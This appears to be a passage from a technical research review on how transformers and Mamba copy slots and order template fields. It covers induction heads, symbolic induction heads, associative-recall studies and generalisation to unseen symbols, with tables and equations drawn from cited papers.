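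In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues studied a broader form of this mechanism called "n-gram heads", which use a sequence of recent tokens for the lookup instead of one. According to Jelassi and colleagues, the 2024 study attributed transformers' advantage at in-context learning to these heads. ContField is the simplest member of this family, and there is good evidence that transformers learn to use longer contexts when the data requires them.

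### Is access to the whole prompt enough?

The transformers might do better than Mamba on longer slots simply because they can attend to any earlier symbol, whereas Mamba, a state-space model, has to rely on its compressed memory. This explanation doesn't require a mechanism specific to templates.

The strongest support for this explanation is that the same gap appears in plain copying. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba and an LSTM to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters each, and the LSTM had about 40 million. All learned to copy strings of the lengths seen in training. On longer strings, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately for Mamba and the LSTM but declined gradually for the transformers. In a separate experiment with strings of up to 300 tokens, transformers needed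 about a hundredth as many training examples as the best of the other networks.

This task has no template, yet the results look much like those on seven-symbol slots, where Mamba scored zero and the transformers did not. A general advantage in copying is therefore enough to predict the result on seven-symbol slots.

However, this advantage also depends on how a transformer uses its access to the prompt, because transformers with the same access differ in how well they copy. Song and colleagues' one-layer transformer could attend to the whole sequence but failed to learn copying because it had no second layer to use what the first had marked. Position encoding also affected copying in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments. Transformers with RoPE, a common method, did much worse on long strings than those with no position encoding or with ALiBi, which weakens attention over distance. Transformers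 with a modified version of ALiBi, in which some heads see only the last few tokens and others see everything without position information, copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 tokens.

The LSTM in Smolensky and colleagues' experiment also had attention but failed on longer slots. This is weak evidence that direct access to earlier tokens is not enough, because the LSTM also did poorly on familiar prompts. A better alternative to the template hypothesis is therefore direct access combined with an induction head, a mechanism that transformers learn for many kinds of text.

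### Why Mamba's memory was probably large enough

There is a simple limit on copying from a memory of fixed size: the memory must have a different state for every string that the network might have to reproduce. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a network with |S| possible states, copying random strings of length L from an alphabet of D symbols, must have an error rate above

$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

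This limit can't explain Mamba's failure on templates. The largest questions in the seven-symbol test contain 28 letter pairs. There are 676 possible pairs, so each carries about 9.4 bits and all 28 carry about 263 bits. Going by the published settings, Mamba's state had roughly 8,000 numbers in each of its 18 layers, far more than it needed to store 263 bits. Jelassi and colleagues likewise note that practical models may have enough memory for the whole text without learning to use it for copying.

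Another of their experiments shows how much the order of the input matters. The network had to find a given sequence in a string and write the tokens that followed it. Training used strings of up to 30 tokens. When the sequence came after the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on longer strings, because they had to process the string before receiving the sequence that determined which part was needed. When the sequence came first, they generalised perfectly, since they only had to detect it in the string and could discard everything irrelevant to the answer.

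Templatic generation combines these two cases. The example comes first, so Mamba could work out the template before it reads the cue. But Swap uses every slot, so Mamba still has to store all the contents. A template that drops most of its slots would require much less memory. Comparing Mamba's scores on the two kinds of template would show how much of its difficulty comes from storing the contents.

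The gap also appears in large language models. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. All the models had been trained on the same text. When the list had 70 or more entries, even a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

### Does Mamba have a version of the induction head?

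Networks with access to the same information may still use different methods, so it helps to look inside them. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) does this for associative recall, a task close to a single step of ContField. The input lists pairs of keys and values, such as `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1`, and ends with one of the keys. If that key is C, the network should answer 3.

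Arora and colleagues trained small networks on lists of 32 key-value pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They then changed the relevant key in the list, which removed the information needed for the answer, and restored the original internal state at a single position just before the second layer. If restoring the state at the value brings back the answer, the first layer must have copied the key there, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the final key works, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer.

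The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest networks tested. Based, DeltaNet and Hyena are alternatives to the standard transformer, and Arora and colleagues group them with the state-space models.

| Network | Original list | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
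| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The transformer carried out the two steps of an induction head in separate layers, while Mamba did the whole lookup within its first layer. Mamba depends on a short convolution, which combines each token with the few before it. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or limited it to the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. It succeeded with a window of two tokens, which suggests that Mamba, too, needs information about the previous token.

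Mamba can therefore learn a lookup similar to ContField's, though a less reliable one. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) also shows theoretically that state-space layers combined with feedforward layers can solve associative recall, using a number of parameters that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Mamba had probably learned a copying method tied to the training lengths, such as stopping after four symbols, because it scored zero on longer slots and failed even on prompts with a single slot. Unreliable lookups alone would not produce a score of zero. Copying a seven-symbol slot takes six ContField steps after the first symbol, so if each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, Mamba would copy the slot correctly about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶).

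Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied much larger models and found less difference in method between transformers and state-space models. In both, a "gather" head collected information from a segment of text at the segment's last token. An "aggregate" head then retrieved the information needed to answer the question from these summaries. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with lines such as "scallops:50". A gather head moves the word and the number to the line break, and an aggregate head later finds the line break that matches the query.

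Very few heads did this. Bick and colleagues removed the later layers of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, and what was left scored 66 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Disabling one gather head reduced the score to 24 percent, and disabling one aggregate head reduced it to 26 percent, both close to guessing. Scores on knowledge tests that required little retrieval hardly changed.

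State-space models had such heads too, but their equivalent of attention shifted more smoothly from one token to another. Replacing just one of these heads with true attention improved retrieval. In models that combine both kinds of layer, the attention layers tended to perform the aggregate step. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* uses this concentration of retrieval in certain heads to design such models, disabling heads one at a time to find those that matter.

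Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the choice of models, since the latter trained networks of up to three layers on artificial data. Arora and colleagues' results are the closer comparison for the templatic experiment, because its networks also learned only from artificial data. But the Mamba model in that experiment had 18 layers, so it could have learned something that a shallow network can't.

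Gathering would be an alternative to ContField for short slots, because a delimiter could hold a summary of the slot before it. But for a slot of seven random symbols, that summary would have to preserve both the symbols and their order in a single vector. An induction head retrieves one symbol at a time, so a longer slot takes more steps, but each step stays equally simple.

### Longer slots need more copying, more slots need more decisions

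The two structural tests differ in what they require of ContField and NextField. The table shows how many slot symbols each operation must write when an answer uses every slot. Where slot lengths vary, it assumes that lengths of one, two and four symbols are equally common.

| Template | First symbols (NextField) | Further symbols (ContField) |
|---|---|---|
| Four slots, familiar lengths | 4 | 5.3 on average, 12 at most |
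| Four slots of seven symbols | 4 | 24 |
| Seven slots, familiar lengths | 7 | 9.3 on average |

Longer slots only add more text to copy, since the number of slots stays within the training range. An induction head with direct access to the prompt copies well, which is a good explanation of why the transformers stayed far ahead of Mamba. That explanation doesn't require slots to have abstract labels, only that the network can detect where a slot ends.

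The transformers' scores also fit a copying mechanism that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose each ContField step succeeds 97 percent of the time, all other steps are perfect, and answers use every slot. One slot of seven symbols then gives a score of 0.83, two give 0.69 and four give 0.48. These scores average 0.67, within the observed range of 0.63 to 0.71. The two GPT-style transformers made hardly any mistakes on familiar sizes, so the longer prompts must still have made each of their copying steps less reliable.

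With seven slots, the average amount of copying is still below the training maximum, so a transformer that can copy the largest training answers should be able to copy these contents too. Yet the scores were far lower than on longer slots. Most of the new difficulty must therefore arise between slots, where an ordinary induction head would predict whatever came next in the question, even when the answer's template requires something else.

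Direct access may still contribute to the transformers' smaller lead over Mamba on this test, because the network also has to look up the first symbol of each slot. But it must first determine from the example which slot to look for. Adding a few attention layers to Mamba and retraining it on templates would help to separate the two effects. If access and induction account for the advantage on longer slots, the modified network should improve greatly on seven-symbol slots. Any smaller gain on templates with seven slots would then show how much access and induction help when the order of the answer is the main difficulty.

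## Putting the slots into the order of the answer

At the end of each slot, the hand-built network must determine which part of the answer comes next. ContField can't do this because it follows the order of the cue's question, which usually differs from the order of the answer. The network instead uses NextField, an operation that Smolensky and colleagues describe as considerably more abstract. NextField takes the order of the fields from the example's answer and their contents from the cue's question.

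### NextField on the Swap prompt

Suppose the network has just written L at position 23, which completes slot y. In the example's answer, `A D E V B C`, slot y holds D E and ends at position 9. Position 10 holds V, so the next field is the delimiter V. The network finds the start of that field in the cue's question, at position 16, and writes V at position 24.

The next step starts from the V the network has just written. In the example's answer, B, the first symbol of slot x, comes straight after V, so slot x comes next. In the cue's question, `Q F G V J K L`, slot x starts with F at position 14, so the network writes F. ContField then adds G.

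| Last symbol written | Its field | Next field in the example's answer | Start of that field in the cue's question | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 20) | A | y, at position 8 | position 17 | J |
| L (position 23) | y | V, at position 10 | position 16 | V |
| V (position 24) | V | x, at position 11 | position 14 | F |

Two productions do this work. As before, f is a position's field label and f* is the label of the position before it. The first production finds the next field and stores its label in a temporary variable, f′:

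- Condition: f*[n] == f[N], where n − 1 is in the example's answer and n is the first symbol in its field
- Action: f′[N] := f[n]

The second production turns that label into a symbol:

- Condition: f[n] == f′[N], where n is in the cue's question and is the first symbol in its field
- Action: s[N] := s[n] and f[N] := f[n]

The first condition has the same form as ContField's s*[n] == s[N], with field labels in place of symbols, so this production is in effect an induction head for labels. Because n must start a field, the search skips E at position 9, which also follows a symbol of slot y but is still inside the slot. The second production uses the label that the first finds, so the two can't run in the same layer.

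NextField determines its place in the template only from the field it has just completed, without counting slots. It applies the same two rules to the second slot and the seventh.

### Fixed words that occur only in the answer

When "x V y" becomes "y was V by x", the first production correctly finds that "was" follows slot y. But the cue's question contains no "was", so the second production finds nothing to copy. A third production then searches the example's answer for the same field and copies "was" from there.

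When the second production succeeds, it sets a flag that blocks the third. Without this flag, the third production would replace the correct F with B in Swap, because slot x also starts in the example's answer, with B. The network often needs the third production as a fallback, because every example answer in the dataset ends with a full stop that the question doesn't have.

The flag that ContField sets to block NextField is needed for a similar reason. Without it, both operations would run after J. ContField would write K, and NextField would then replace K with V, which follows slot y. The complete answer would be `J V F`, which contains only the first symbol of each slot.

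### Why more slots make this step harder

An answer with k slots separated by single delimiters uses NextField at least 2k − 1 times, which is 7 times for four slots and 13 for seven. Each search also has more candidate fields in a larger template.

Writing the wrong slot can also lead to further mistakes, because NextField continues from that slot's place in the order. In Swap, a network that wrongly started with slot x would write F G and then treat the answer as complete, because slot x comes last in the example's answer. In a seven-slot answer, one mistake could make the network skip several slots or repeat some.

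These features make NextField the most likely place for failures on templates with many slots. However, small errors adding up can't explain the drop in scores, so each step must also become less reliable. Competition for attention may contribute a little. Going from four slots to seven might raise the number of near misses in the first production's search from about 8 to about 15. If each unmet condition divides a position's attention weight by 148, as in the earlier example, the weight on the correct position falls only from 95 to 91 percent. A more likely cause is a lack of reliable labels for the fifth, sixth and seventh slots. NextField compares labels, so without reliable ones it would fail even if the network had learned both productions perfectly.

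Two results would point away from NextField. If the first wrong symbol usually came in the middle of a slot, the main problem would be copying. If the network did just as badly when the answer used only one of the seven slots, the problem would be finding the slots, since such an answer needs hardly any ordering. The published scores are for complete answers, so they don't show where the first mistake occurs.

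### Three kinds of attention head in language models

The closest match to NextField in large language models comes from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's main task, a prompt contains complete lines such as `iac ^ ilege ^ iac` and `ptest ^ yi ^ ptest`, and ends with the incomplete line `ks ^ ixe ^`. The complete lines follow the rule ABA, so the answer is `ks`. Under the other rule, ABB, it would be `ixe`. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B got 95 percent of prompts with two complete lines right.

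Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last item of each complete line with the earlier items and mark it as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use those marks to predict whether the missing item is an A or a B. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token in the incomplete line that corresponds to that letter and copy it.

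To test this, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts that have the same answer but follow different patterns. One prompt follows ABA and ends with `ks ^ ixe ^`, and the other follows ABB and ends with `ixe ^ ks ^`. The answer to both is `ks`, which is A in the first prompt and B in the second. They then copied a head's output from the second run into the first. The answer should stay `ks` if that output represents the token `ks`, but change to `ixe` if it represents the slot B.

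They measured the change with a score. Let y be the original answer and y′ the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the intervention. If z and z* are the model's raw scores for an answer before and after the intervention, then

$$s = \big[z^*(y') - z^*(y)\big] - \big[z(y') - z(y)\big].$$

The results fitted the three stages. Changing certain early heads at the last item of each complete line, or certain middle heads at the end of the prompt, shifted the answer as if the variable had changed. To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two ABA prompts with the last two tokens exchanged, and found later heads that carried the token itself. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring heads reached about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. A score of 1 multiplies the odds of the new answer against the old one by only about 2.7, so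 the computation is spread over many heads.

Yang and colleagues also disabled heads in order of their scores. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all of the model's more than 5,000 heads to get the same effect.

They repeated the search in 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Every model that did well on the task had all three kinds of head, in the same sequence of layers. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in Llama-3.1 70B on letter-string analogies (if `i j k` becomes `i j l`, what does another string become?) and on analogies between synonyms or antonyms. The verbal analogies relied on a partly different set of heads.

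### Which parts of NextField these heads match

The stages correspond fairly well to steps in the hand-built program.

| Heads | Where they attend | Closest step in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | From the last item of a line to the matching item earlier in that line | PARSE, when it gives a symbol in the example's answer the label of the same symbol in the question |
| Symbolic induction | From the end of the prompt to the last items of the complete lines | NextField's first production, which finds the next label |
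| Retrieval | From the end of the prompt to the matching item in the incomplete line | NextField's second production, which finds the symbol with that label |

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives further evidence that choosing a label is separate from looking up its contents. It studied the same task in three smaller models. One of them, Gemma 2-2B, got 17 percent of ABA prompts right with one complete line and 99 percent with ten. When Wessel copied the outputs of all three kinds of head from a ten-line prompt into a one-line prompt, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 percent. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised it to 67 percent, so the earlier stages also contributed.

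Wessel also gave Gemma prompts that contained only the incomplete line, which isn't enough to determine a rule. Copying in the outputs of 16 symbolic induction and retrieval heads from an ABA prompt made the model answer with the first item 56 percent of the time. Copying them from an ABB prompt made it answer with the second item 73 percent of the time.

The clearest evidence for two separate steps comes from "function vectors". Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that certain heads produce a vector representing the task that a prompt demonstrates. Wessel added such a vector for ABA to prompts without any complete lines, and accuracy rose from 1 to 86 percent. With the vector added but the retrieval heads disabled, accuracy was only 13 percent. The vector evidently determined which variable the model used, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to find the right token. In NextField's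 terms, adding the vector and disabling these heads is like setting f′ by hand and then removing the second production.

Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. A head's symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.86 with its function vector score, but only 0.11 with its ordinary induction score. A trained model might therefore use different heads to continue a slot and to choose the next one, as the hand-built network does. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports another partial parallel in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. When these models assign words to one of two classes, some of their heads are in effect induction heads keyed on a class.

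But the identity-rule task leaves out much of what makes NextField difficult. Each item is one token, the separators never change, and the model writes only one token. It chooses between two variables and never has to work out its next step from a slot it has just completed.

The symbolic induction heads also match differently from NextField. Yang and colleagues couldn't tell from the rules ABA and ABB whether these heads look for the preceding variable or for a position in the sequence, so they used the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. They compared the similarities among the heads' queries, and among their keys, with the pattern each explanation predicts.

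| What the heads might match | Correlation for queries | Correlation for keys |
|---|---|---|
| The preceding variable, as in NextField | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| The place within the line | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Position fits both cases better. These heads seem to do the job of NextField's first production mostly by position, which is closer to a rule such as "the fourth item repeats the second".

### A small transformer that numbers the places

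*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) describes a more complete mechanism of this kind, found in a small transformer. The model had two encoder and two decoder layers, each with eight attention heads. It had to translate symbols into colours and rearrange them according to a function defined in the prompt. After training on 10,000 prompts, it solved 98 percent of 2,000 new ones.

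For example, a prompt might give the question `B S A`, the colours `A = red` and `B = blue`, and the definition `A S B = blue red`. The definition shows that S reverses the order of its two arguments, so the answer is `red blue`. The model finds this answer by numbering places:

1. In the colour definitions, each symbol picks up its place in the question. A is third and B is first.
2. Each colour picks up the place of its symbol, so red is now marked "third" and blue "first".
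3. In the definition of S, each colour on the right picks up the place of its symbol on the left. There, blue is marked "third" and red "first".
4. To write its first output, the decoder attends to the first colour on the right of the definition and picks up the mark "third".
5. An output head looks for the colour marked "third" in the colour definitions and copies it, which gives red.

For the second output, the decoder attends to the second colour in the definition, picks up "first" and writes blue. This procedure closely follows the formula $u'_k = u_{\varphi(k)}$ from the start of the report. Steps 3 and 4 find φ(k), the source of output k, and step 5 retrieves its contents.

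Tang and colleagues traced the circuit by replacing heads' outputs with averages. Doing this to the heads that supply the place numbers removed the numbers from the later heads that depend on them. Across the first three outputs, the main output head gave most attention to the correct token more than 90 percent of the time. After that, two other heads partly took over.

Tang and colleagues then swapped the position information for A and B that enters in step 1, while keeping the output head's query fixed. The head's attention moved from red to blue, as the explanation predicts. They did not show that this fully controls the model's answer, because several heads do similar work and they changed only one route.

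Steps 4 and 5 correspond to NextField's two productions, one of which uses the example to find what to write next, while the other finds the matching contents for the new question. But this decoder finds its place in the definition by counting the tokens it has written, whereas NextField uses the field it has just completed. Counting tokens works here because each part of the answer is a single colour. In a template, the third token could belong to the first slot, the delimiter after it or the second slot, depending on the first slot's length. A transformer could use Tang and colleagues' method when the example and the cue have identical layouts, but otherwise it would have to count slots.

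### Ordinal mapping and recall of whole templates

A network could therefore solve Swap by storing the rule "second slot first, then first slot" as a list of numbers. This ordinal mapping is a serious alternative to NextField, since both Tang and colleagues' circuit and the symbolic induction heads rely heavily on position. It has the same weakness as numbered slot labels, which is that the network never has to count past four in training. The mapping also requires the network to keep two counts, one for the slots in the question and one for the slots it has already written in the answer.

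The two explanations predict different errors. Suppose a template's answer has three slots in the order z, x, y, and researchers begin the network's answer with the contents of x instead of z. NextField looks up what follows x in the example and writes y next. A network that counts slots has written one, so it writes the second, which is x again. In ordinary answers, the counting network's mistakes should also tend to stay within one slot, while NextField's should disturb the order of everything that follows.

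Another possibility is that the network recognises the whole ordering as one it learned in training. Smolensky and colleagues review related ideas. Swaminathan and colleagues explained in-context learning as recalling a stored schema and binding its places to new contents. Wies and colleagues concluded that a model mostly uses its prompt to identify a familiar task and learns little new. Recall would be easy for the 69 orderings in the training range, but the network would still have to read the delimiters from each example, since they vary between prompts.

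Wessel's results fit this idea quite well. The relevant heads existed before the model saw any complete lines, and a single stored vector could replace most of what the examples contributed. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the input to an existing circuit rather than build a new one. However, the task had only two simple rules, and a model can hardly store a separate vector for each of the 13,699 orderings of a seven-slot question.

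Tang and colleagues' 98 percent doesn't rule out recall either. They made sure that no test prompt repeated a complete set of definitions from training, but individual functions could recur. A function with two arguments and up to five outputs has at most 62 possible patterns (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), and the 10,000 training prompts contained at least 20,000 function definitions, so every pattern had probably appeared in training many times. The evidence against recall in their model comes from the circuit, which reads the order from the definition each time.

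Researchers could leave some orderings of four template slots out of training and test the network on them. If the network recalls complete orderings, it should fail, even though the templates are a familiar size. It should succeed if it uses NextField or an ordinal mapping that can combine familiar numbers in new ways. The transformers' partial success on seven slots is already evidence against recall of complete orderings, though a network might piece together a longer answer from shorter patterns.

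| Explanation | Unfamiliar ordering of four slots | Seven slots | Typical effect of one wrong slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextField | Success | Success if the labels hold up | The following slots also go wrong |
| Ordinal mapping | Success if numbers recombine freely | Failures where the counts pass four | The following slots can still be right |
| Recall of whole orderings | Failure | Failure | The answer follows another familiar ordering |

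### How symbolic are these mechanisms?

Yang and colleagues interpret their three kinds of head as a form of symbol processing. The heads represent a variable in the same way whatever its value, and they use that representation as a pointer to a token stored elsewhere. Yang and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with the view of language models as "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce statistical patterns. They also see it as evidence against the claim that networks need built-in symbolic machinery, although they point out that transformers have some helpful features from the start, such as matching by similarity and separate keys and values.

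A critic can object that the variables are only positions. In the identity-rule task, A is always the first item and B always the second, so "repeat A" and "repeat the first item" are the same instruction. Wessel likewise describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation. Yang and colleagues would partly agree, since they propose that symbol abstraction heads build variables out of relative positions. But a position can serve as a variable if the model processes it the same way whatever token is there. The three stages also appear in letter-string analogies, where the model can't just copy the answer.

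That seems a good defence of the claim that the heads use variables in some sense. It helps less with templates, because a slot's position in the string depends on the lengths of the slots before it. A network that can use "the first token" as a variable may still be unable to use "the first slot" as one.

Another objection is that the heads' outputs aren't fully abstract. For symbol abstraction heads, Yang and colleagues found that the similarities among outputs had a correlation of 0.56 with the pattern expected for variables and 0.24 with the pattern expected for tokens. In the first version of their paper, they said that the model more likely carries out an approximate version of the three stages.

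They reply first that an abstract code can occupy part of a head's output while other parts carry information about tokens. As evidence, a decoder that learned to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate with entirely different ones. Their second reply is that human reasoning also depends on content, so traces of this dependence don't show that a system lacks symbols.

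Wessel's experiments suggest that the degree of abstraction varies between models. In Llama 3.1-8B, copying the outputs of symbolic induction heads between one-line and ten-line prompts worked equally well whether or not the prompts shared tokens, raising accuracy on ABA to 83 percent in both cases. In Gemma 2-2B, copying between prompts with no tokens in common had 69 percent of the effect of copying between prompts with shared tokens, and in Qwen 3-4B it had 52 percent.

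*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a less symbolic account of how models learn patterns from a prompt, in which induction heads work with other heads that find earlier contexts similar to the current one. Such a circuit could perform part of NextField's function, because a context such as "just after V" occurs in both the example and the cue. But the paper leaves open whether the circuit could learn abstract relations from a few examples. The very low correlation between ordinary and symbolic induction heads is also evidence that ordinary ones aren't enough for identity rules.

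It isn't clear how far this applies to the small transformers that Smolensky and colleagues trained. GPT-2 has no clear symbol abstraction heads, which might mean that such heads form only in large models or after training on a lot of text. But *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn to complete abstract templates when it trains on them directly.

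A modified identity-rule task would give evidence more relevant to templates. If each item in an ABA line could be one to four tokens long, a model could no longer find the first or second item at a fixed token position. Heads that still selected the right item would be tracking something much more like a slot. A rule that required the model to write several items would also show whether the heads choose each item based on the one before it or by counting.

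## Applying a template to symbols never seen in training

A slot that works as a true variable should accept any symbol. But all three trained transformers scored below 1 percent when the slots held pairs of capital letters, which had appeared in training only in one-symbol echo prompts. Of the results Smolensky and colleagues report, this fits least well with the idea that trained transformers contain mechanisms like PARSE and GEN, which treat all slot contents alike.

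The echo prompts did teach the networks something about capital pairs. A typical one is `Q ZW A ZW . Q VI A`, continued by `VI .`. If these prompts cover all 676 capital pairs, two per prompt, there are at least 338 of them, or about 0.12 percent of the training set. The full GPT-style transformer got only 0.03 percent of training prompts wrong, so it must have solved most of the echo prompts and can evidently write a capital pair in some circumstances.

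The transformer hardly ever solved prompts in the new-symbols test, even when the template was tiny. If every number of slots and every slot length is equally common, one test prompt in nine has a single slot containing a single symbol. Such a prompt differs from an echo prompt at most in its delimiters. Even if all the transformer's correct answers came from these prompts, it would have solved only about one in 15 of them.

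### Symbol-bound rules and poorly trained vectors

One possible explanation is that the network's template rules work only for particular symbols. For example, the network could use each embedding to record whether the symbol is a lower-case pair, a capital pair or a special character, and learn rules that apply only to lower-case pairs. Smolensky and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.

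The other possibility is that the rules are general but the vectors for capital pairs are too poorly trained for the rules to work on them. For example, ContField has to match one VI with another VI rather than with ZW. To write VI, the network must also produce a vector that fits VI's output weights, the numbers it uses to score VI as the next token. An echo prompt trains these abilities very little because its cue contains only one capital pair, so the network never has to choose among several.

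The difference matters for the hypothesis about internal mechanisms. The trained networks have nothing like the hand-built network's variables if their rules are tied to particular symbols. But if the problem lies in the vectors, the networks might have such variables and lack only usable codes for the new symbols. The hand-built network avoids this problem because its designers gave every symbol a fixed one-hot code.

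### Why copying a new symbol is harder than classifying it

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied new symbols with what they call template tasks. Each open place in their templates, called a wildcard, holds exactly one symbol, and different wildcards must hold different symbols. In one task, a network reads short programs of two forms:

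- `α=1; β=-1; print(α)`, with the label +1
- `α=1; β=-1; print(β)`, with the label −1.

Here α and β stand for variable names, and the test programs use names that never occurred in training. The network classifies each program, so its answer is always a label that appeared in training.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn any classification task of this kind, provided that no string fits two templates. The proof covers a very wide one-layer transformer with random weights, in which training adjusts only the output layer. For a string x that fits template z, the error satisfies

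$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}.$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the network's answer, $f_*(z)$ is the correct label, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. When n is large, the bound holds with probability at least about 1 − δ. The quantity ρ measures the variety of symbols. With two wildcards and 1,000 equally common names, each name occurs in one in 500 examples, so ρ is 500. More examples alone can't reduce the error to zero, because the second term shrinks only when the examples use more names.

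A task with two templates, one for a repeated symbol (AA) and one for two different symbols (AB), shows why. A transformer compares positions within a string, so the new string CC resembles AA because the two positions match in both. A network with only fully connected layers has no such comparison built in. In effect, it treats two strings as similar if they have the same symbol in the same place. CC shares no symbol with AA or AB, so the network has no basis for labelling it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that these networks fail on new symbols however much data they train on. This supports Marcus's criticism of the older networks but shows that it doesn't apply to transformers on classification tasks.

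Copying is harder because the answer is the new symbol itself. An attention head multiplies a symbol's vector by its value and output matrices, whose product can be called M. Suppose the symbols A, B and D have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the network trains on copying A and B. Training can then build

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

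which copies A and B perfectly but turns D into zero. Nothing in training rewarded the network for preserving the third direction.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one attention layer. As the embedding dimension grows, random vectors become nearly perpendicular, and early training on other symbols no longer reduces the error on a new one. In their experiments, too, larger embeddings made the networks worse at copying new symbols. To fix this, they replace M with M + bI, where I is the identity matrix and b is a single trainable number. In the example, D then becomes bD, and training on A and B is enough to increase b. The proofs cover only the start of training.

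They also add a multiple of the identity, aI, to the product of the query and key matrices, which makes it easier for a head to attend to identical symbols. On several template tasks, this cut the training data needed by about a factor of ten. Making both changes to the language model GPT-2 adds just 288 parameters to its 117 million. The modified model predicted Wikipedia text slightly better, with perplexity (a measure of error) falling from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

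The copying theorem doesn't fully explain the templatic result, because it describes networks with many more dimensions than training symbols. Smolensky and colleagues' transformers had 512 dimensions and trained on 676 lower-case pairs, so the vectors for these pairs could span the whole space. If they do, a matrix that copies all of them exactly must be the identity, and it will copy a capital pair too. A trained matrix could still fail on new vectors, because it only has to copy well enough to rank the right symbol first.

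### When new symbols become nearly identical

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, identified another obstacle, which appears when a prompt contains several new symbols. They trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The network had to write out each step of its reasoning, which meant copying the symbols for the facts it derived. The new symbols in the tests came from 100 tokens in the vocabulary that never occurred in training.

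During training, the output weights of these unused tokens became almost the same vector. The networks used a single set of vectors for both reading and writing symbols, so the unused tokens also became hard to tell apart in the prompt. For two symbols i and j that never occur as answers, Lazić and colleagues proved that each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the distance between their weights according to

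$$\lVert W_j' - W_i' \rVert \le (1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert W_j - W_i \rVert.$$

The primes mark the weights after the step, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and r is the maximum length of the vector that the network compares with the output weights. The quantity p is the highest probability that the network assigns to either symbol on any training example. Once the network has learned that these symbols are never the answer, p is tiny and the distance shrinks at every step.

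Smolensky and colleagues used no weight decay, so λ was zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any shrinkage. But Lazić and colleagues observed that the vectors of unused tokens became more alike even without weight decay, when they trained with the AdamW optimiser and normalised the last layer's output. This is probably because each training step pushes all the unused symbols' weights in much the same direction, away from the vectors that should produce other symbols.

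Capital pairs are a milder case because each can be the correct answer to an echo prompt. A transformer that solves these prompts must keep the pairs' vectors somewhat distinct, so its failure on templates can't be due to a complete collapse of those vectors. The vectors could still be too similar for the transformer to match reliably among several pairs.

Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies. One added copy heads, which have their own queries and keys but send the original symbol embeddings almost directly to the output. Another froze all embeddings at their random starting values, and a third replaced them with new random values every 100 training steps. The team varied the number of training symbols from 150 to 9,600.

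| Embeddings during training | Standard transformer | Transformer with copy heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with even one new symbol | Handles one new symbol after training on 9,600, but fails if all are new |
| Frozen | Generalises to new symbols | Generalises, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset throughout training | Generalises after training on enough symbols | Generalises |
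| Reset for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises, except after training on only 150 symbols |

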